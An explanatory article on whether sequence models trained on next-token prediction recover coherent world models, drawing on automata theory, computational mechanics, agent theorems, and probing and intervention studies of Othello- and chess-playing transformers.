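# Can a sequence model predict well while holding an incoherent world model?

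## Predicting sequences and recovering the states behind them

A sequence model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a sequence and assigns a probability to each thing that could come next. The large language models behind chatbots are sequence models of text, and researchers have built others for taxi routes, board games, proteins and the paths of planets. Such a model can be right almost every time, but researchers disagree over what follows from that. Some hold that a model this accurate must have learned the facts and rules that produced the sequences, such as the layout of the streets or the law of gravity, while others think it can predict well without any consistent picture of them.

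### How a sequence model learns

The items in a sequence are its tokens. A token can be a word or a piece of a word in text, a turn in the record of a taxi ride, or a move in a board game. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "so long and thanks for", where a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer string.

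The probabilities depend on the model's parameters (also called weights), often billions of numbers that start at random values. During training, the model receives real sequences and assigns probabilities to the next token at each point. The training program then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Jurafsky and Martin liken the procedure to a game that the computer scientist Claude Shannon devised around 1950, in which a player guesses a text letter by letter and is told the right answer after each wrong guess.

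A penalty called the cross-entropy loss sets the size of the adjustment. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If the next word was "all", the loss for the model above is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it was "that", the loss is 2.53. Training lowers the average loss over a very large number of tokens. The formula does not refer to streets, boards or planets, so anything the model learns about them is a by-product of learning to predict the next token.

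Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the numbers at each position in the sequence using those at all earlier positions. The last layer converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and researchers who want to find a world model inside the network have to look for it there.

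An older design, the recurrent network, reads tokens one at a time and has to fit whatever it will need later into a single running summary. A transformer can look back at the whole history at every step, so, as *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out, nothing in its design pushes it to compress that history into one summary.

Researchers test how well a model predicts on held-out data, which are sequences kept out of training. A model that had merely memorized its training set would do badly on them. But held-out sequences normally come from the same source as the training sequences and have the same statistics, so they are called in-distribution. A high score on them is weak evidence of how well the model will predict out-of-distribution data, which have different statistics. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen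 and colleagues, 2024), a study of Manhattan taxi routes, more than 95% of the models' routes were valid on familiar kinds of trip, but only 65% to 80% were valid when the start and end points came from a different distribution.

### A walker on a line

It is easier to see what a model could be missing when the world is small. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a walker on a line with a handful of positions. Suppose there are five, numbered 1 to 5, and the walker starts at 1. The tokens are left, stay and right, and the walker can't go left from 1 or right from 5. The sequence "right, right, left, stay" takes it to 2, then 3, then back to 2, where it remains. Each sequence in the paper has 100 moves, chosen at random from the legal moves at each step. The model is given only the moves, not the positions.

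The state of this world is the walker's position. A state is the set of facts that determine which continuations are possible or likely. Once you know the walker is at 2, you don't need to know how it got there to work out what it can do next. In the Manhattan study, the state of a taxi ride is the current intersection and the destination. For a planet, the state is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies involved.

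Computer scientists call a world of this type a deterministic finite automaton. It has five parts: a finite set of states, a finite set of tokens, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and token, a start state, and a set of accepting states. On the line, the transition function takes position 3 and "right" to position 4. Illegal moves lead to an extra "reject" state with no way out, and the accepting states are the five positions. "Deterministic" means that the current state and the token determine the next state, though the moves can still be random.

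The states and the transition function are the world model of the line. Researchers also use the term for whatever corresponds to them inside a trained network. A trained model has recovered the world model when the states and transition function it implies match the true ones.

Here is what the walker can do from each position:

| Position | Legal next moves | Is "left, left" legal? | Is "right, right" legal? |
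|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, right | no | yes |
| 2 | left, stay, right | no | yes |
| 3 | left, stay, right | yes | yes |
| 4 | left, stay, right | yes | no |
| 5 | left, stay | yes | no |

Positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same next moves. A model that mistakes 2 for 3 will therefore still predict the legal next moves correctly, and a test that looks one move ahead cannot detect the mistake. A test that looks two moves ahead can, because "left, left" is legal from 3 but not from 2. Similarly, "right, right" is legal from 3 but not from 4.

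A common check, the next-token test, is weaker still. It measures how often the model's most probable next token is legal in the true state. Vafa and colleagues ran it on five types of network trained on the five-position line, and all five scored 100%. But "stay" is legal at every position, so a program that always printed "stay" would also score 100%, with no information about the walker.

The training penalty is more demanding than this, though perhaps by less than one would expect. Over a long random walk the walker spends 4 steps in 13 at one of the two ends, where two moves are equally likely, and 9 in 13 in the middle, where three are. A model that always has the right position pays on average

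(4/13) × ln 2 + (9/13) × ln 3 ≈ 0.97

per move. A model that ignores the history and always gives the overall frequencies of the moves (5/13 for "stay" and 4/13 for each of the others) pays about 1.09. So the whole incentive to keep track of the position comes to about 0.12 per move, and a model that tracks it most of the time has already collected most of that.

A model is coherent if it allows the same set of continuations after histories that lead to the same state, and different sets after histories that lead to different states. "Right, right, left" and "stay, stay, right" both end at position 2, so if a model allows "left, left" after only one of them, no single position fits its behavior. "Right" ends at 2 and "right, right" ends at 3, so a model that allows exactly the same continuations after these two has merged distinct positions.

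Both requirements are necessary, because each is trivial to meet alone. A model that ignores its input treats histories that share a state alike, but it also treats all other histories alike. A model that gives every history its own set of continuations never confuses two states, but it treats histories that share a state differently. In their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues call treating same-state histories alike compression, and telling different states apart distinction. Their standard for full recovery requires both. After every history, the sequences that the model can generate must be exactly those that are legal from the true state. Since trained networks give almost every token some tiny probability, the researchers count a token as possible only if its probability is above a threshold, such as 1%.

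### Kepler and Newton

Planetary motion is richer than the walker's world, which contains little besides the next move. People learned to predict it accurately before they knew the laws that explain it. In the 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. The ellipse gives a planet's future positions almost perfectly, but it doesn't explain why the planet follows that path, and it is of little use for problems other than orbits.

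Isaac Newton's later theory starts from forces. The attraction between two bodies is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the bodies and G is a constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion this formula yields Kepler's ellipses. It also yields the answers to questions that the ellipse leaves open: how strongly the sun pulls on the planet, say, or where the planet would go if the sun suddenly had twice the mass.

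*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a sequence model could predict orbits. A Keplerian model fits an ellipse through all the earlier points of the orbit and continues the curve. A Newtonian model uses only the last two positions, which are enough to determine the planet's current position and velocity. It then calculates the force and uses it to predict where the planet will be one small step later. Both methods predict the same next position on an undisturbed orbit, so testing predicted positions can't show which one the network has learned. Vafa and colleagues (2025) therefore tested their transformer on forces after finding that it predicted orbits almost exactly.

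Some of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. For Vafa and colleagues, the world model of an orbit is Newtonian, and a network without it has fallen short. Liu and colleagues also call a network that fits ellipses a coherent world model, though a Keplerian one. In their usage, a network can have a consistent picture of its domain and still be unable to answer a question about forces.

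### What it means to have a world model

In this literature, "the model has a world model" can mean at least three things, and people who seem to contradict each other are sometimes using different meanings.

In the plainest sense, a model has the world model if its output is right, meaning that its possible continuations match the legal ones after every history. The 2024 paper by Vafa and colleagues uses this definition. Its advantage is that a tester doesn't need access to the network's internals.

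Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that perfect prediction is not enough for a world model. A program could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a giant table, but to them it seems unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game. On their account, a network has a world model if its activations encode the state in a form that a simple function can read off. Researchers usually check this with a linear probe. They freeze the trained network, record its activations on many sequences, and fit a weighted sum of the activations to predict some quantity, such as the walker's position. If the weighted sum also works on new sequences, the activations contain that information.

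But the state might have been easy to read from the input all along, so Li and colleagues also require that an equally simple function of the raw input fail to give it. On the line, for example, the walker's position is always 1, plus the number of rights, minus the number of lefts. A weighted sum of the moves gives the position without a neural network, so a successful linear probe on this world would be almost no evidence of what training had achieved.

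The network must also use the state it encodes. Its activations might hold the state where later layers never read it. To rule this out, researchers change the activations and observe the output. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment on a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews and had a neuron that tracked the review's sentiment. The network wrote positive text when the experimenters fixed that neuron at one and negative text when they fixed it at zero. This is good evidence that the network used what it encoded, at least for one narrow feature of the world.

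The last meaning concerns what a model does with a new task. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a new, usually small dataset. It changes the model's weights, whereas a prompt, as Jurafsky and Martin note, does not. Suppose a researcher labels positions 1 and 4 "yes" and the rest "no", then fine-tunes a model on a hundred labeled walks. Many rules would fit those examples. The correct rule goes by position, but a rule about the last few moves might fit nearly as well. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on certain kinds of rule when the data leave several open. If the model has the line's positions as its world model, it should extend the labels by position, so that any new walk ending at 4 gets a "yes".

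Vafa and colleagues propose this as the test that matters because people use large pretrained models for new tasks. Transfer is a model's performance on a new task after training on another. A model with a bias toward the true state should transfer well to any task that depends on that state.

A network can pass one of these tests and fail another. The lookup table produces the right output but has no readable state. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) describes an orbit-predicting network that encoded a planet's speed and its distance from the sun until fine-tuning on a narrow dataset erased both. A probe of the frozen network would detect part of the Newtonian state, but a test by fine-tuning would not.

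### Three views

One view is that a model that learns to predict well also learns a world model. Jurafsky and Martin write that language models gain knowledge of language, concepts and the world simply by learning to predict the next word. The usual reason given is that knowing the state behind a sequence is the best way to predict what comes next.

Another view, which Vafa and colleagues defended in 2024 and again in 2025, is that a model can predict well without a coherent world model. It can come close to a perfect score with a collection of local rules that give right answers on common inputs and fail when the task changes.

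The outcome also depends on how people build and train the model. Liu and colleagues got a Keplerian or a Newtonian transformer depending on how much of the past it could attend to, and *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* adds a second training objective to push the network toward a compact summary of its history.

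## The theoretical case that prediction requires a model of the world

On a podcast in 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) quotes the remark and calls the intuition natural but not formal. But there are formal versions, some decades old, which prove that a good enough predictor or agent must carry information about the states behind its data. The theorems differ a lot in how good it has to be.

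### Exact predictions determine the automaton

Vafa and colleagues proved in 2024 that a model recovers a deterministic finite automaton, such as the walker on the line, if and only if its next-token predictions are exactly right after every valid history. Predictions are exactly right when the model gives positive probability to every token that is legal in the current state and zero probability to every other token.

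A model that allows the right sequences also allows the right next tokens, because a single token is a sequence of length one.

For the other direction, suppose the predictions are exactly right, and take a valid history s and a continuation a₁a₂…aₖ. The model can generate this continuation only if it gives positive probability to a₁ after s, to a₂ after sa₁, and so on through aₖ.

- If every token in the continuation is legal, each of these longer histories is valid too. The assumption then applies at every step, so all k probabilities are positive and the model can generate the continuation.
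- If some token is illegal, let aⱼ be the first such token. Everything before it was legal, so the model is still at a valid history and gives aⱼ probability zero. The model can't generate the continuation, and the automaton rejects it as well, because the reject state has no way out.

Either way the model and the automaton agree, which is what recovery means.

This is strong enough to rule out even confusing positions 2 and 3. A model that places the walker at 3 after "right" will allow another "left" after "right, left", when the walker is really at 1. Since "right, left" is itself a valid history, this is a wrong next-token prediction.

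The proposition requires the model to be right "after every valid history", which is a demanding condition. The five-position line has more than 10⁴³ legal sequences of 100 moves, and any training or test set can contain only a tiny fraction of them. The proposition also does not cover predictions that are nearly right, a gap that Vafa and colleagues go on to exploit. And it concerns only which moves are possible. A model that gave "left" a probability of 98% wherever "left" was legal, and split the rest among the other legal moves, would meet the condition while badly misjudging how often the walker makes each move.

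### The smallest summary that predicts the future

An older theory, computational mechanics, deals with probabilities. *What Is a Macrostate?* traces it to work by James Crutchfield and Karl Young in 1989. The theory puts two histories in the same group if they give the same probabilities for every possible future, not just for the next token. It calls these groups causal states.

*An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* points out that any method of prediction sorts histories into groups, since it makes the same prediction for some and different predictions for others. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that the causal states are the unique smallest grouping that predicts as well as possible.

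Causal states lose no predictive information, because all the histories in a causal state have, by definition, the same probability distribution over futures. Any other summary of the past makes the same predictions for two histories that it groups together. If it predicts as well as the causal states do, those predictions are correct, so the two histories have the same distribution over futures and belong to the same causal state. The other summary can therefore split a causal state into smaller pieces but can't merge two of them. It needs at least as much memory as the causal states, and anyone who has it can work out the causal state from it.

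Causal states also come with a rule for updating them. If two histories give the same probabilities for the whole future, and the same token then follows both, the extended histories also give the same probabilities for everything after that token. So the current causal state and the next token determine the next causal state. The causal states and this transition function together form a world model in the sense used so far. A perfect predictor of any design has to contain that much information.

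But this is a model of the data, which may not reveal everything about their source. If the walker carried a lamp that had no effect on its moves, no sequence of moves would show whether the lamp was lit, and the causal states would not encode it. In a less artificial example, a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, even though the force on the planet is proportional to that mass. A record of the planet's positions therefore contains almost no information about its mass.

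The name "causal state" can mislead. *Causal blankets* (2020) notes that these states support conclusions about what would happen under different circumstances only if the data include the whole system. Otherwise, they are just the states that predict best. The minimality theorem excludes histories of probability zero, so it does not constrain what a predictor does after a history that never occurs.

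### The even process

The even process, a standard toy example, shows both how much perfect prediction requires and how little a predictor loses by falling short of it. The process produces a sequence of 0s and 1s in which every run of 1s between two 0s has even length, as in 0110011110. It has two states, "even" and "odd". In the even state, it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability, staying in that state after a 0 and moving to the odd state after a 1. In the odd state, it always emits a 1 and returns to the even state.

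To predict this process exactly, you need to know whether the length of the current run of 1s is even or odd (its parity). If it is even, the next token is a coin toss, and if it is odd, the next token must be a 1. One bit of memory is enough to track the parity, since it only has to flip at every 1 and reset at every 0.

A predictor that has no such memory and sees only the last 20 tokens can still get the parity right if they include a 0, by counting the 1s since that 0. It fails only if all 20 tokens are 1s. Starting from the even state, 20 1s in a row require ten coin tosses to come out as 1, with a certain 1 after each. Starting from the odd state, the first 1 is certain, and the other 19 also include ten coin tosses. The probability is (1/2)¹⁰ in both cases, so the predictor cannot determine the parity at 1 position in 1,024.

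The cost is even smaller than this suggests. The process spends two thirds of its time in the even state, so a perfect predictor has an average loss of (2/3) × ln 2, or about 0.462 per token. After 20 1s, the best the limited predictor can do is give the next 1 a probability of 2/3. That costs it an extra 0.174 on average at those positions, and almost nothing when spread over the whole sequence:

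| Tokens the predictor can see | Positions where it lacks the parity | Extra loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 32 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.0002 |
| 40 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.0000002 |

A predictor with a fixed-length window never reaches the minimum loss, so, as the theorem implies, any predictor that does reach it must track the parity. But the 20-token predictor comes within 0.04% of the minimum without tracking anything, and anyone training it would be unlikely to notice the difference. When the run is longer than its window and has odd length, the predictor gives a probability of 1/3 to a 0 that can't happen.

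### Belief states in a trained transformer

An observer who knows the rules of the even process still has to work out which state it is in. If the observer starts watching partway through, the best estimate before any token arrives is 2/3 for even and 1/3 for odd. If the first token is a 1, the estimate becomes 1/2 for each. A second 1 returns it to 2/3 and 1/3, and it keeps alternating until the first 0, which shows that the process is in the even state.

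These estimates are belief states. A belief state is a summary of the past that keeps all of the past's information about the future, and here it is a list of probabilities over the hidden states. To update it, the predictor multiplies the probability of each hidden state by the chance that this state would emit the token just seen and move to a given new state, adds up the results for each new state, and rescales the totals to sum to one. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) distinguishes transient states, which a predictor passes through before it settles, from recurrent states, which it keeps returning to. The even process has two transient states and two recurrent ones.

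Shai and colleagues used this theory to predict what they would find inside a transformer. They generated data from small processes with known hidden states, trained transformers on next-token prediction, and calculated the correct belief state for every input. Then they used a linear probe to read the belief states from the activations in the residual stream, the running list of numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to.

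Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Each of its belief states is a list of three probabilities, so you can plot it as a point in a triangle. Together, the points form a fractal. The researchers found a two-dimensional projection of the 64-dimensional activations that closely reproduced this fractal.

A flexible enough fit can find patterns that aren't there, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal took shape gradually during training. It was still there when they fitted the probe on 20% of the data and applied it to the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the probe mapped every point to the center of the triangle. As prediction loss fell during training, the representation of the belief states became more accurate.

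But Mess3 is a fairly easy case. Belief states that are far apart in the triangle also have very different next-token probabilities, so a network that learned only those probabilities would show much the same pattern.

The second process is more informative because many of its 36 belief states share next-token probabilities with others. It repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows that a random bit comes next predicts 50–50 whether it is the first of the pair or the second, although the two situations have different futures. The distances between belief states in the transformer's activations matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than the distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). So the network had kept distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction.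 The researchers had to combine activations from all the layers to recover these distinctions, because the last layer had lost some of them.

Shai and colleagues argue that next-token training produces this because a distinction with no effect on the next token may affect a later one, and a model that has discarded it will then predict worse. This argument is close to a proof for a recurrent network, which has only its running summary of earlier tokens, but not for a transformer, which can look back at the tokens themselves. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) note in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that next-token training doesn't guarantee a belief state in the final layer. Someone has also built a transformer by hand that predicts the two-random-bits process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. The evidence that trained transformers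 do represent them linearly is therefore experimental and doesn't follow from a theorem.

The finding covers processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, while language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. For natural language, the full list of probabilities would be too long to fit in the residual stream, so a model could hold only a compressed version, and the theory doesn't yet specify what the compression would keep. The researchers also didn't change the activations to test whether the network used its belief states to make predictions. A 2024 follow-up found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which suggests that it isn't specific to transformers.

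### Agents that cope with a changed world

Other theorems start from what an agent can do. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, its policy is the rule it uses to choose them, and its regret is how far its results fall short of the best possible.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a single decision. Its payoff depends on that decision and on variables in its environment that the decision doesn't affect. Image classification is one example. Someone then changes the environment, for example by fixing one of the variables at a certain value, or by tossing a weighted coin to choose between two such changes. The agent is told what the change is and has to decide well without retraining.

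If the agent decides optimally under every change of this kind, its decisions determine the full causal model of the variables that influence the payoff, meaning which variables affect which and with what probabilities. The theorem requires that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, and it holds for all but a set of extremely fine-tuned tasks. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities are at most proportional to that regret, though weak causal links may be lost.

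The proof is a recipe for extracting the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent earns 1 for guessing a hidden bit Y correctly and 0 otherwise, and we want to know how likely Y is to be 0 when someone forces another variable, X, to be 0. Call this probability p. If X is forced to 0, guessing "0" earns 2p − 1 more on average than guessing "1". If Y is forced to 1, guessing "0" earns 1 less. Now tell the agent that the first change happens with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, and raise q slowly from zero. At first the agent guesses "1". It switches to "0" when the two guesses are equally good:

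q × (2p − 1) = 1 − q

If the switch comes at q = 0.625, then p = 0.8. Repeating the procedure with X forced to 1 gives a second value of p. If the two values differ, X has an effect on Y.

The theorem implies little about a sequence model tested only on data from the source it was trained on, because it applies only to agents that also do well after the world has changed. Richens and Everitt point out that a learner can know the joint probabilities of two variables perfectly and still be unable to tell which one causes the other. Perfect in-distribution prediction is therefore compatible with either causal direction.

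### Agents with long-range goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the world fixed and varies the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. The agent can reach every state from every other and always sees which state it is in. A goal is a series of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. The agent's policy is deterministic. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest that any agent could achieve.

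Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem is that the agent's policy determines an estimate of P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability P = 0.7 and an agent with a failure rate δ of 10%, the error is at most 0.07 at goal depth 101 and at most 0.007 at depth 10,001. An agent that fails often must still have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. The bound is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is nearly five times P itself, so the agent might have learned nothing about that transition.

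We can illustrate the proof with the walker on a slippery line, where "right" from position 3 succeeds only some of the time. We offer the agent a bet on how often "right" will succeed in a hundred tries from position 3. Before the tries begin, the agent uses its first move to commit to either "at most r successes" or "more than r successes". A good agent picks the likelier option. If it bets on "more than r" for every r below 70 and on "at most r" from 70 upward, the success rate is about 0.7. Similar bets on every state, action and outcome give the whole transition function, and they only require someone to observe the agent's choices.

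The researchers tested the method on simulated agents in a world of 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell as the goals got deeper, at about the rate in the bound.

By contrast, a companion theorem shows that an agent optimal only at goals for the next step reveals nothing about the transition probabilities, because it needs to know only which action is best, not how good each one is. The theorem doesn't quite apply to a sequence model, which outputs probabilities and not just a choice. But it does suggest that the case for a world model depends on long-range competence, which next-token scores don't measure directly.

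The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the true state, whereas a sequence model sees only tokens. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also allows random policies, provided that δ is below one half. The result then holds even if all states look identical to the agent, because the goals are still about the true states. The agent has to know the probabilities to make its first choice, even if it can do no better than act at random afterward. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, as in next-token prediction, this argument fails, and an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying states.

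The theorems in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) come closest to the situation of a trained model, because they assume good performance only on average. One of them concerns memory. Suppose an agent's memory is the same after two different histories, but the right answer to some question is "yes" with 90% probability after one and "no" with 90% probability after the other. The agent has to do badly after at least one of them. If every evaluation involved a pair like this, its average regret would be at least 0.44. The bound shrinks in proportion to how often such pairs come up. If they come up in 1 evaluation in 1,024, the rate at which the 20-token predictor loses the parity, the bound is only 0.0004. The theorem guarantees nothing about distinctions that the evaluation never tests, and Nayebi observes that no theorem of this type could.

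## Evidence that trained predictors encode the state of their world

A perfect predictor must encode the state of its world, but trained networks are only nearly perfect, so researchers have to examine their internals to find out what they encode. Much of this work uses board games, because the state of a game is essentially its board and a short program can compute the true board after any list of moves.

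### A network trained on Othello moves

Two players play Othello on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the center. On each move, a player places a disc on an empty square so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. A disc can change color many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who owns each square.

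In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The network was not shown the rules or the board, and it started with no information that C4 is next to B4.

On new games, the network's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. A second network, trained on a much smaller set of games between human players, had an error rate of 5.17%. To rule out memorization, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it. A network trained on the remaining games had an error rate of 0.02%.

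Li and colleagues then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty from the activations at one layer. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, got 1.7% wrong on the trained network and about 26% on the untrained one.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that a nonlinear probe might itself compute the board from a record of the moves. The comparison with an untrained network partly addresses this, because that network's activations also contain information about the moves, and the same type of probe couldn't recover the board from them. But training might have made the record of moves easier for the probe to use without producing a representation of the board.

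### How an edit to the activations works

To find out whether the network uses the encoded board, Li and colleagues changed it and watched the predicted moves. Researchers call such a test an intervention, and this one had five steps:

1. They ran the network on an unfinished game and used the probes to read the encoded board, B.
2. They picked a square, say one with a white disc, and worked out which moves would be legal on a board B′ where that disc was black.
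3. Partway through the network, they adjusted the activations at the latest move in small steps until the probe for that square reported black.
4. They let the next layer run. It partly undid the change, because it also drew on unedited activations from earlier moves, so they repeated the edit after each remaining layer.
5. They took the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on B′, and counted the illegal moves on this list and the legal moves missing from it.

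The list of moves fed to the network stays the same throughout.

This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because a probe would find a copy of the board just as easily if the network didn't use it to predict moves. Editing an unused copy would leave the predicted moves unchanged, and many of them would be wrong for B′. If the network gets its moves from the encoded board, the edit should make it predict the legal moves of B′, including any that are illegal in the actual game.

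In 1,000 test positions, the unedited predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the legal moves of B′. The edit reduced this to 0.12. The edit worked just as well on another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach. The network can't have memorized the right moves for those boards, because they never came up in training.

### A simpler code for the board

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT encodes squares as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, not as black or white. "Mine" means black on black's turns and white on white's turns, so no single weighted sum can convert one code into the other. A linear probe got 99.6% of squares right with the "mine" and "yours" labels, compared with 75% with the black and white labels.

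This largely settles the worry about the probe, because a weighted sum is too simple to replay all the captures in a game. The encoding still isn't perfect, with an error rate of 0.4% per square, or about one wrong square for every four boards.

The linear code also makes editing easier. Instead of adjusting the activations in small steps, Nanda and colleagues added a vector at every layer:

x′ = x + αp

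Here x is the list of activations, p is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at the chosen square, and α sets the strength of the edit. This worked about as well as the original method:

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's color, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's color, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
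| Change a disc's color by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Add a vector in the second half of the game (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |

The last row is included because of an unexpected finding that, from about move 30, the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the probe could read the whole board. Late in the game, few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal, so the network may have a shortcut that doesn't need the full board. The edits still worked in these positions, which suggests that the network uses both the shortcut and the encoded board. An intervention can show that the encoded board affects the prediction, but not that the prediction depends on it alone. Later work on Othello-GPT attributes much of its play to local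 rules.

### Later tests of the Othello result

Later work supports this result. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether a layer held more than one linear copy of the board state. The researchers removed the directions used by a probe with 99.4% accuracy from the layer's activations, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe got 33% of squares right, no better than chance, so the layer had no second linear copy.

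A linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, one for each of the three possible contents of each of the 64 squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) showed that these directions are related. They built each direction from a vector for the square and a vector for its contents, and the resulting probe reached 99% accuracy with little more than half the parameters. Edits based on either probe brought the errors close to zero, even when several squares were changed at once. However, the researchers tried many edit strengths on each test case, so the edits probably look somewhat more reliable than they would at a fixed strength.

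Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on mixtures of standard Othello and its variants. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing color. A probe trained on one game could edit the encoded board of the other almost as well as a probe trained on that other game. Another variant kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares. When the researchers fed in a standard game and applied a single fixed rotation to the activations at any layer except the last, the network predicted the right moves in the scrambled notation. This intervention shows that the encoding doesn't depend on the particular tokens.

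Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, retrained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to models with 7 billion parameters. After training on all the synthetic games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models produced two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 3% and 6%. The two-move error rate for models trained on human games was between 22% and 37%.

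Yuan and Søgaard also aligned the activations of pairs of models and found similarities of 69% to 97%. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the original probes and edits, but that seems doubtful. The aligned models had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on synthetic games still chose an illegal move 27% to 38% of the time. Two networks that receive the same moves might also have similar activations because both encode the moves. And since the researchers didn't edit the activations, their result can't show that the models use the information they share.

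*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) is about how Othello-GPT represents the rules of the game rather than the board. The model's top choice is almost always legal, but the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules, such as playing on an occupied square. They left the question of causation to future work, so here too it is still unknown whether the network uses these distinctions when it chooses a move.

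The edits show that Othello-GPT encodes the current board and uses it to predict legal moves. They don't test whether the network arrives at the same encoding after every sequence of moves that leads to the same board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) draws a broader conclusion from the probes and edits, arguing that Othello-GPT has a "systematic understanding" of the game.

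### Chess networks trained on human games

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that Nanda and colleagues had poor results when they tried their methods on the Othello network trained on human games. This raised the possibility that only large synthetic datasets produce a usable board representation. Karvonen suspected that the human dataset was too small, and switched to chess, where far more games are available.

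Karvonen trained networks of 8 and 16 layers on 16 million games from the website Lichess, feeding in the written moves one character at a time. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish. Linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of six types of piece in either color. They were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% on an untrained network.

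For the intervention, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on that square. If the network used the encoded board, it should now play as if the piece were gone. Over 5,000 positions, 92% of the moves it produced were legal on the board without the piece. Without the edit, only 40.5% were, mostly because the network still moved the piece that had been removed from the board.

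Part of this improvement could have come from the edit discouraging the network from moving that one piece. But the network also sometimes moved other pieces onto the square that the edit had emptied, which lowered the share of moves that were legal on the original board from 99.9% to 85.4%. Since 92% of its moves were legal on the edited board, at least 6.6% were legal only if the piece was gone. This is hard to explain unless the network uses the encoded board to find free squares.

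The edits were less clean than in Othello. About 8% of moves were still illegal on the edited board, and in one example removing a pawn blurred the encoding of the other pawns. In *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, Davis and Sukthankar (2025) found that an edit must get weaker as the game gets longer, or the network's output stops making sense as chess.

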